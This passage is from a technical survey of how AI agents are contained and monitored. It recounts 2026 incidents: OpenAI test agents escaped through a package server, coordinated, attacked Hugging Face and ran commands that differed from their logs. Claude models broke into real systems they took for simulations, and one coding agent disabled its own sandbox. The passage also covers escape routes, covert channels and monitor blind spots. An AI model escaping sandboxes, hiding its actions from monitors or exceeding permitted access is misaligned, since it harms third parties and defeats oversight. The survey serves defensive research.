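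The policy also has to be correct, and the facts it uses have to be true. Ciliberto and colleagues separate these two conditions. Let s be the system's record of events and w the actual state of the world. C(s) means that the record satisfies the written policy, ρ(w, s) means that the record describes the world accurately, and Safe(w) means that the world is as the company intended. A correct policy is one for which:

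ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) ⇒ Safe(w)

In the example, C(s) means that every file in the record is under /work/report/. This does not guarantee safety, because if someone has saved the payroll there, the agent can read everyone's salary even though the record is accurate and satisfies the policy.

ρ(w, s) holds only if the recorded facts are true, so the record must include every file the agent has read and identify each one correctly. Tether gets these facts from system calls, PocketFlow from the text of a path, and LeanGuard from its adapter. A plain sandbox depends less on reported facts, because the kernel that applies the rule also opens the file.

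The last shared assumption is that the hardware and the software beneath the check work as expected. Tether's threat model, for example, excludes kernel exploits and sandbox escapes. A verified kernel makes this assumption much smaller but does not remove it. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, about 1,200 lines of boot code, and any devices that can write to memory directly. The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing, so the time an operation takes might still leak information about one program's data to another.

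## When effects bypass the wrapper

In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests that the companies believed were cut off from the internet. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a network service that the tests allowed them to use, and Anthropic's through a connection that a misconfiguration had left open. Both were failures of complete mediation, and both companies have published detailed accounts of what they had assumed and how long they took to notice.

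### The permitted path at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran without the safeguards of the company's released products, in sandboxes that were meant to have no internet access. They could still install software from Artifactory, a package manager that OpenAI hosted internally, which had internet access so that it could download packages.

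The isolation depended on Artifactory doing nothing for the agents except supplying packages. But the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to make it contact other sites for them.

The tests also depended on the agents staying separate from one another, but they all used the same service, Artifactory, and could leave messages there. METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, examined this part of the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) notes that using the main message board required only the permissions for installing a package. As METR understands it, Artifactory's designers did not aim to stop users from communicating.

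On July 9, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI reports that its network controls refused the connection and that the agent then went through Artifactory. Artifactory had the access that the agents lacked, which made it part of the trusted base, but it was far too complex to verify as Anderson's requirements demand.

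METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

OpenAI describes the search for ready-made answers as a main cause of the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. They could already produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI and METR agree that impossible tasks played a large part. The benchmark included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. A sandbox that contains agents while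 they make progress may come under much more pressure when they are stuck and have plenty of time.

METR also found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, the recorded command differed in places from the one that ran. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records. For any monitor at tool dispatch, approving the recorded command provides no protection if a different one runs.

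### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI's agents had reached the internet through Artifactory by May 26. Between then and July 20, when the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, several employees saw parts of the problem.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team observed some of this activity, but the tests continued |
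| June 26–27 | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | Staff investigated an alert, linked it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Took it offline, revoked credentials, blocked the known routes and resumed testing |
| July 8 | Regained internet access through a different flaw | Did not notice |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
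| July 19–20 | Gained control of an internal research cluster | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and identified the link to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not recognise that its agents were involved until nine days after the first intrusion.

The repair in early July removed the routes that OpenAI knew about, but agents could still reach a shared service that had internet access. They found another way through it within about a day of the restart. Fixing individual flaws can work against an attacker who gives up or moves on, but thousands of agents with the same task will probably keep trying.

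After July 20, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the test environment, required microVMs for these workloads, and at first blocked all outgoing traffic. Its new design assumes that an attacker may take over any single workload or supporting service, and aims to ensure that this alone doesn't open a path to the internet. The company now also requires monitors that read its stronger models' written reasoning during tool-using evaluations. If a monitor raises a severe alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

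OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company improved them using what it learned from this incident, so they could do worse on an unfamiliar one. METR's investigation did not cover the fixes, and the evidence that they work comes from OpenAI.

*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports a further case from September, in which OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to reach a remote chatbot. As with Artifactory, the channel was intended for another purpose.

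### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. A further search in August found a fourth.

All four happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for Anthropic. Claude's task in each test was to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet and neither company knew. Nobody had checked every network path before the tests began.

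| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It copied user data and deleted records. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. |
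| Internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it recognised that the target was real. |

The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. The earliest of the other three took place in April and came to light in late July. The two victims that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed either.

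The first search missed the January incident because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked some of them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found no other case of similar severity. The scale of the second search is reassuring, but testing the connection before the first run would have taken much less work.

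In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude seemed to believe that everything it reached was part of a simulation. By September, after more analysis, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards this belief despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

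The false statement in the prompt probably made matters worse, because it offered no protection and gave Claude a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic now asks evaluators to tell a model not to access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access.

One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic reports better results from monitors that block actions during a test, but the miss is a reason for caution about any defence that relies on reading a model's reasoning, including OpenAI's. A firewall that refused every outside connection would do so regardless of what the model wrote.

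Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It then introduced a classifier that looks for escape attempts or unexpected internet access and, if it detects either, blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation.

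Outside evaluators now have to commit to a set of practices as well:

- Cybersecurity tests run without internet access by default, and the sandbox connects only to the model's API. Evaluators check this before every evaluation.
- The model under test first looks for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision and with instructions to stop if it gets out.
- Evaluators confirm that each task has a solution, since agents are more likely to leave the permitted scope when a task is impossible.

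In September, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently.

### Anthropic takes its evaluations offline

The August rules concerned cybersecurity tests, but Claude also took unintended actions on the live web in other work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) groups these into four categories. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the four break-ins.

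*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The cutoff will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents, according to *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026).

The limits on the fetching tool failed in a different way from Irregular's sandbox. Anthropic had given Claude a route to the web and expected the tool to restrict how Claude used it. Removing the route is blunt, but it doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing every way of using the tool. It also makes tests less realistic, and Anthropic had written in July that evaluators need to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. A company whose product has to browse the web for customers cannot solve the problem this way.

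### Flaws around and beneath the sandbox

Even a sandbox with no open network path depends on the software around it. A trusted program outside the sandbox may act on files written inside it, and so do something the sandbox would have blocked. A kernel flaw such as Copy Fail can break the isolation completely.

On July 19, OpenAI's agents used another Linux kernel flaw, which was already public, to escape a container and take over the machine beneath it. Green criticises OpenAI for rebuilding Artifactory earlier that month without fixing the flaw, although it had been known for weeks. Threat models that exclude kernel exploits, as Tether's does, therefore assume both that the kernel is well designed and that somebody installs fixes before an agent finds the flaws.

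Some sandboxes fail because the agent can change them. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) cites a case in which the coding agent Claude Code switched off its own sandbox after the sandbox blocked a command. The agent didn't need to find a flaw in the isolation because it had access to the setting that controlled it. The sandbox therefore failed Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof.

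CoSAI also describes a test of nine leading models against a sandbox that combined several Linux protections. Some models found a gap in its system-call filter unprompted. The filter's builders had assumed it would recognise every form of a forbidden call, even though the kernel's documentation had warned about this mistake for a decade. Newer models tried a wider range of standard attacks but did not find the gap. CoSAI considers this consistent with the effects of safety training, but warns that such training varies between models and further training can undo it.

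Sandboxes had these gaps before AI agents existed. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Tal Garfinkel, 2003) draws on several rounds of building a sandbox that intercepted the system calls of ordinary programs. One common mistake it lists is overlooking indirect paths to a resource, which fairly describes what happened with Artifactory. Another is misjudging what the operating system will do with a call. Tether's unproved translation of system calls runs a similar risk.

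CoSAI recommends testing a sandbox before each run, for example by checking that connections fail and that protected files are inaccessible. It also recommends raising an alarm when the sandbox blocks an action, since repeated blocks may be the first sign that an agent is trying to escape. A test before each run would very likely have revealed the open connection at Irregular. It would have been less useful at OpenAI, where the direct connection was closed as intended and nobody yet knew about the flaws in Artifactory.

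### Is sandboxing enough?

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, discussed this question at the end of September. He presents himself as judging other people's arguments, and the events he recounts partly support both sides. OpenAI missed several warnings and left a known flaw unpatched, which suggests more careful work could have prevented much of the damage. But another agent found an unintended channel in September, after the company had spent two months strengthening its defences.

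In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues that the break-in at Hugging Face was more about containment than about the attacker, and that security principles some three decades old still determine the outcome. Anthropic's four incidents are good evidence for this, since the company believes that none would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. On this view, the problem in 2026 was badly configured and badly monitored sandboxes, and the remedy is to run them properly.

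Isolation has limits because many agents need access to the outside world to do their jobs. CoSAI gives the example of a consumer agent that cancelled a stranger's reservation while booking a gym class. No isolation boundary would have stopped it, because the agent had permission to use the interface. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, evaluators deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where it took a series of unauthorised actions. In theory, isolation is also limited by covert channels, which leak information through side effects such as timing.

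Anthropic concludes that secure infrastructure can only be one of several layers, and that Claude should behave well when other layers fail. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI found that its production prompt and surrounding software could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer in ExploitGym. But METR reports that OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and that a single agent started the main message board. At that scale, even rare misbehaviour is likely to happen somewhere.

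McKerchar's position therefore seems right for tests that need nothing from outside the sandbox, provided that someone checks the isolation and keeps the underlying software up to date. It does not extend to an assistant with access to its owner's email account, because some of the assistant's effects have to leave the sandbox, and something other than the sandbox must decide which ones.

Anthropic's rules for evaluators allow an otherwise offline sandbox to contact the model's API. In the test of nine models, some agents used that connection to reach other sites. The provider's service could retrieve web pages, though the sandbox's builders had assumed that the connection led only to a model. Developers can avoid this by keeping the agent's loop outside the sandbox, as Microsoft does, so that the code inside never needs to contact the model. Otherwise, they have to restrict both the address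 the sandbox can reach and what the provider's service can do.

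## When a correctly enforced policy still lets harm through

An agent can still cause harm even when every outside effect passes through a monitor that applies its rules exactly as written. A rule may differ from what its author meant, or a fact may change after the monitor has checked it. A monitor that watches one run at a time cannot enforce some requirements, and some harm comes from actions that a sensible policy has to permit.

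### Rules lost in translation

Most policies start as prose, such as an airline's instructions to its staff, and somebody has to turn the prose into rules. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured what goes wrong when a language model does the translation. Their compiler splits a policy into clauses and uses an open-weight model to turn each clause into a rule that blocks certain tools under a certain condition. Ordinary code then checks each rule against the list of tools and their arguments. The compiler repeats the extraction five times and keeps the rules that appear in most of the attempts.

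On the policies from τ²-bench, the checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline (37%) and 7 of 53 for the shop (13%). The faulty rules named real tools, so they could easily have looked plausible to a reviewer. For example, the shop's policy tells agents to authenticate the customer first, and the model wrote a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had done so. This included the tools that look the customer up, so no conversation could start. A stronger model also wrote faulty rules. Of 91 candidates from a frontier model, six depended on an argument that their tool does not take, and one of its finished rules would have refused every call in the airline's system.

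Errors like these make a monitor too strict, so users will soon complain, but a rule that never blocks anything is harder to notice. In NOMOS's AgentDojo version, a rule that forbids a call under some condition treats that condition as false if the call lacks the argument it checks. If the model attaches such a rule to the wrong tool, the rule loads without an error and has no effect, much like the vacuous specifications that Dafny accepted. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, 15 of 105 attacks went through while such a rule was in place. After the compiler replaced the rule's condition with a broader one, no attacks went through, but the share of harmless tasks that agents completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. LeanGuard avoids this silent failure by denying any call whose conditions it cannot evaluate.

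Rules can also fail in combination. Yu and colleagues wrote a file of two rules that each passed the checks but together left the agent stuck, and the file loaded without an error.

Structural checks don't show whether a rule means the same as the policy. A telecom company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model instead wrote a rule that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying the rules over recorded sessions from an agent with no monitor. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful sessions.

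This kind of replay finds rules that block too much, but it can't distinguish a rule that is too weak from a good one, because both block little in ordinary sessions. In the travel tests, one attack succeeded because a compiled rule was weaker than the clause it came from.

The compiled rules still cut the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Yu and colleagues measured this by checking the agents' calls against a separate encoding of the policy. The monitor was working as designed when it allowed the remaining violations.

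*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) sets two criteria for translating a written policy into rules. Coverage means that every relevant requirement in the policy has a rule, and faithfulness means that every rule is justified by a requirement. The paper's method numbers the requirements and links them to rules in both directions, which exposes any that lack a match. A model also translates each rule back into prose without seeing the original. This would probably have exposed the billing error, because the rule would have come back as a ban on billing customers who owe money. Another step compares the rules' decisions with those of a model that has read the written policy. This comparison would miss an error in the rules if the model misread the policy in the same way.

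### Facts that change before the action

A correct rule can also let harm through if the monitor applies it to outdated facts. A monitor may correctly find that an action is safe in the current state, but if the state changes before the action takes effect, the action may no longer be safe.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies this gap with 16 operations on computing infrastructure. In one, an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and proposes to promote it. Before the promotion happens, another program changes the snapshot's record to include either a failed validation, which makes the promotion unsafe, or just an audit note, which makes no difference.

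A common defence gives each record a version number and refuses the action if the number has changed. This stops the unsafe promotion, but it also stops the safe one. The alternative puts the safety condition into the database command that makes the change, so the database checks and writes in one step. The team tested both on a PostgreSQL database, with a second program that changed the data at the worst possible moment.

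| Method | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Safe actions blocked, share of trials with a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| Check first, write afterwards | 45.5% | 0% |
| Refuse if anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| Refuse if the record's version has changed | 0% | 80% |
| Check the condition as part of the write | 0% | 0% |
| The same, but with authorization checked separately beforehand | 9.1% | 0% |

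The last row is the closest to an agent gateway, which decides on a call before a separate system carries it out. The 9.1% shows that unsafe writes can happen, but it probably overstates how often they would. When changes arrived at random times, unsafe writes occurred in at most 0.5% of attempts with separate authorization and at most 0.2% with a separate check of all the conditions. An attacker who could influence the timing might cause them more often.

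The version check also depends on where the version number comes from. When the runtime used its own record of what the agent had read, no unsafe write got through. When it used the number in the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions across three small models led to unsafe writes. One model often wrote a different number from the one it had read, which sometimes matched the new version by chance. LeanGuard's rule against treating the model's claims as evidence is therefore sensible even without an attacker.

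Checking the condition as part of the write protects only against dangers that someone has listed. Zheng and colleagues added five that the conditions did not mention, such as deleting a file just after another job had started to use it, or granting a role after its approval had expired. All five got through in every trial. The cruder version check had no rules for these dangers either, but it stopped three of them because the record had changed.

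Adding the missing condition does not always fix the problem. For the file deletion, a check for other users of the file worked if they had finished registering before the deletion began. When registration and deletion overlapped, the deletion still went ahead in all 100 trials. This stopped only when both programs had to take the same lock first. The lock adds only about 0.2 milliseconds, but whoever writes the agent's policy also needs some control over the other programs that use the data.

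### What the monitor's record leaves out

Rules about earlier events depend on a record of those events. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how much existing benchmarks record. They replayed stored sessions through MonPoly, an established monitor for rules in temporal logic, without running any agents. From AgentDojo they took 123 benign sessions and 6,680 attacked sessions with GPT-4o, 1,931 of which had ended in a successful attack. They also used 483 attacks from STAC, a benchmark in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one.

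The team wrote five general rules. They cover calls that delete something, remove a protection, spend money, send data out or change a setting, and each requires an earlier approval. The rule for deletion, which applies at every moment in a session, is:

for every action a: destructive(a) ⇒ approved(a) at some earlier time

The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the STAC attacks. They also flagged 36 of the 123 benign sessions, or 29.3%.

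A better monitor would not have helped. On STAC, three other monitors, one of which has a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, flagged exactly the same 347 attacks. The problem was that sessions hardly ever contained an approval. No AgentDojo session did, and only 6 of the STAC attacks had a call that looked like one. The rules therefore flagged nearly every call of the listed types, as a keyword list would have. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where payments are both the normal work and the usual attack, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign sessions.

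More detailed logs would not solve this for AgentDojo, because its user speaks only once, at the start, and never has a chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, where the customer talks to the agent throughout, 52.5% of recorded sessions contain permission before the agent changes something. The 29.3% figure therefore reflects the benchmarks more than it reflects temporal rules, and a deployment that records approvals could do much better. Rules with time limits remain largely untested, because none of the attack benchmarks records the time of each call. Kekatos and colleagues could try them only on logs they had written themselves.

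Session history reduced false alarms when it contained useful information. A narrower banking rule flagged a payment only if the recipient had not appeared in an earlier account record. This lowered false alarms from 44.0% to 24.0% of benign banking sessions, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%.

An attacker could then manipulate the history. The monitor recognised account records by their format, so it also accepted text in that format from an untrusted message. One planted line reversed the verdict in 94% of the flagged banking sessions, and in 99% of the flagged sessions under a similar rule for email. The team then required each record to come from the response to a lookup that the agent had made, as AWS's Dogwood rule for transfers does. The planted lines no longer worked, and neither detection nor false alarms changed. The weak and strong versions gave identical results on sessions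 without planted lines, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the difference. The stronger rule still relies on the lookup tool to return accurate records.

### What no monitor of single runs can enforce

Accurate facts and complete records still leave some policies out of reach. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a policy. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. Let OK(σ) mean that a run σ satisfies the policy. A monitor of this kind needs three things to be true:

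1. The policy judges each run by itself. A program satisfies it if OK(σ) holds for every run σ of the program.
2. A violation is permanent. If OK(τ) is false for a finite run τ, it is also false for every continuation of τ.
3. A violation shows in finite time. If OK(σ) is false, it is already false for the first i steps of σ, for some number i.

Schneider's simplest example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". Suppose an agent attempts this sequence:

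send, read, read, send

The monitor allows the first send, changes state at the first read, and stops the agent at the second send. It can stop the agent at that point because no later action could undo the violation.

Suppose a customer who pays must eventually receive the service. After "pay", the seller has not yet broken the policy, because the next step might be "serve". The same is true after any finite number of steps, so the monitor never reaches a point where it should intervene. It can prevent the seller from doing anything except serve after the payment, but if the seller does nothing, the customer gets nothing. Agent-C's rule that an agent must close its files has the same limit.

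Even some safety properties can't be enforced by a monitor. A rule that no customer may wait more than ten seconds has a clear moment of violation, but a monitor can't prevent the violation because it can't stop time from passing.

Stopping the program is not the only possible response. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, described monitors that can also suppress an action or insert one. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), they proved that this extends what a monitor can enforce. Suppose the policy requires every payment to come with an entry in a ledger, so that a valid run consists of complete pairs. An edit automaton can hold each payment back until the entry arrives:

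| The agent attempts | The monitor releases | Effects so far |
|---|---|---|
| pay | Nothing | None |
| record | pay, record | One complete pair |
| pay | Nothing | One complete pair |
| (the agent stops) | Nothing | One complete pair |

A monitor that can only allow an action or stop the agent cannot enforce a policy that requires an entry after each payment. If it allows the payment, the agent may stop before making the entry. If it refuses the payment, it also blocks runs in which the agent would have made the entry.

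The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do, so the monitor keeps reaching points where it can safely release the actions it has held. These properties include every safety property and any policy made up of complete transactions. Cordon's outbox applies much the same idea to a whole task.

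A rule that every opened file must eventually be closed does not qualify if there are two or more files. An agent could close every file it opens but always open another first, so the files would never all be closed at once and the monitor would hold the actions forever. The monitor also has to make a held action look completed to the agent, which is impossible if the agent needs a real reply, for example to an email.

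Edit automata still see only one run at a time, so they cannot enforce noninterference exactly, because it compares runs that start with different secrets. Consider a banking program that greets every customer, and the earlier one that greets only customers with more than $10,000:

| Program | Balance of $500 | Balance of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Greets everyone | Greeting | Greeting |
| Greets only rich customers | No greeting | Greeting |

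Only the second program reveals anything about the balance. But if the balance is $50,000, both programs produce the same run, and a monitor that sees only this run cannot tell them apart. As Schneider notes, the monitor can still enforce a stricter policy that rules out the leak. For example, it could block all messages after the program reads the balance, but this would also stop the harmless program. The label rules in Tether and the LLMbda interpreter are more selective versions of this kind of policy.

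Stopping a run early never breaks a safety property, but it can leak information. If a monitor blocked greetings only for balances above $10,000, the harmless program would reveal whose balance was above that amount.

### Harm inside permitted actions

On AgentDojo's banking tasks, NOMOS blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent redirected the injected payment to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy permits. A tighter rule could stop this, but it would also interfere with paying regular bills.

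Other harm depends on what a file or message means, as with the malicious code changes that Tether cannot detect and the misleading replies that got past LeanGuard. Kekatos and colleagues applied their five rules to R-Judge, a collection of agent records labelled safe or unsafe. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, a small difference. Most of the unsafe records involved disclosures of private information, false claims or bad advice, which did not show in the sequence of tool calls.

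Permitted actions can also carry information that nobody meant them to carry. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except its caller. Hook (2007), in *Confinement*, summarises the three kinds of channel that Lampson identified:

- Storage channels, such as a file that another program can read.
- Legitimate channels, such as the bill for a service, whose amount might depend on the customer's data.
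- Covert channels, which were never intended for communication, such as a program's effect on the load of a shared computer.

Sandboxes and labels deal mainly with storage channels. Every message an agent is permitted to send is a legitimate channel, because its wording or the choice to send it may depend on a secret. Lampson started with total isolation, in which the program calls no other program, but that is rarely practical. His weaker rule requires any program it calls to be either trusted or confined as well. The package server that OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet was not confined and should not have been trusted.

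Covert channels are the hardest to close. Hook quotes a 1975 paper by Lipner, who thought that the other two kinds could be closed cheaply but that closing covert channels would slow the system unreasonably. A more modest aim is to limit how much can get out. An observer who sees one of k possible outputs on each of n occasions can learn at most this much from them:

n × log₂ k bits

Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. Limiting a program to that many answers protects a long document well but could still expose a short code. This count also leaves out anything the timing of the answers reveals.

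A monitor's refusals can also leak information. If it denies access to a record, the agent may infer that the record exists and is sensitive, and could then reveal this in a message that the policy permits. Ordinary label tracking misses this leak because the agent never received the record's contents. *Causality Laundering* presents the Agentic Reference Monitor, which tries to track this influence. It keeps a graph of tool calls, their results and the sources of each piece of data. When it denies a call, it adds the denial to the graph and links it to the next call. It blocks a call if the graph shows that a denial may have influenced it.

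The link is a guess based on timing, because nobody can see whether the model was influenced. According to the paper, the monitor will block some harmless calls and miss leaks that take several steps. The paper does not claim full noninterference. In the evaluation, the monitor blocked the attack in all three hand-built scenarios, one of them about a denial. A simpler monitor that checked only whether a value had appeared in an earlier call missed all three attacks. These results show that the graph can represent the problem, but the paper does not measure false alarms.

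Taken literally, the published algorithm could let a single denial stop the agent entirely. It blocks whatever call follows a denial, and that block is also a denial, so the next call would fail too. A practical version would need to narrow the rule, perhaps to calls that send data outside.

Less informative refusals would reduce the leak, but they make agents perform worse. Zheng and colleagues gave agents different explanations for blocking an action that had become unsafe. Agents tried the action again in 48.2% of cases when the message said only that the record had changed and included a possibly outdated copy, compared with 1.6% when it named the failed condition and the current value. Operators have to choose between helping an honest agent recover and telling a manipulated one less. Detailed reasons seem safe enough where the agent is already allowed to read the data behind them.

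### Judgement by people and models

People can judge questions of meaning that fixed rules miss, such as whether a customer intended a payment or whether a code change looks suspicious, but the result depends on their attention and on what the approval screen shows them. If one session in 100 contained a successful attack, reviewers would see about 41 false alarms for every attack caught, given the error rates of the five general rules. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing which sessions a person should review, but not for blocking calls automatically. If the agent keeps running during the review, the reviewer has to act quickly. The rules gave warning before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful AgentDojo attacks, typically just one call ahead.

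An approval can also go out of date, so NOMOS, like LeanGuard, accepts each confirmation only once. This causes more interruptions, because the agent has to ask again when a write fails.

Language models can review far more actions than people can, but their reviews add delay. Yu and colleagues rebuilt PolicyGuard, a system in which a model reads the whole conversation before each call that would change something, and found that it made simulated airline sessions take 74% longer on average. Their own fixed rules decide in microseconds. They also note that PolicyGuard's quality fell when its developers replaced the reviewing model, so an operator would need to test it again after every model update. *Causality Laundering* uses no language models in its decisions, on the grounds that a reviewer of the same kind as the agent may fall for the same manipulation. A reviewer that sees only a summary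 of effects, as in Caper, should be less exposed to manipulation, but Caper still allowed some destructive commands.

How much certainty is lost depends on whether the reviewer can only refuse calls or can also permit them. Suppose a call c must pass both the fixed rules and the reviewer:

allow(c) ⇔ rules(c) ∧ review(c)

Schneider's analysis implies that a reviewer that can only block actions the rules permit cannot break a safety property. If it is careless or manipulated, it may block useful work or miss harm that the rules also miss, but the rules' guarantee still holds. If the reviewer can instead grant exceptions, as in Progent and Flowsh, the guarantee no longer covers the excepted calls, and the reviewer becomes part of the trusted base.
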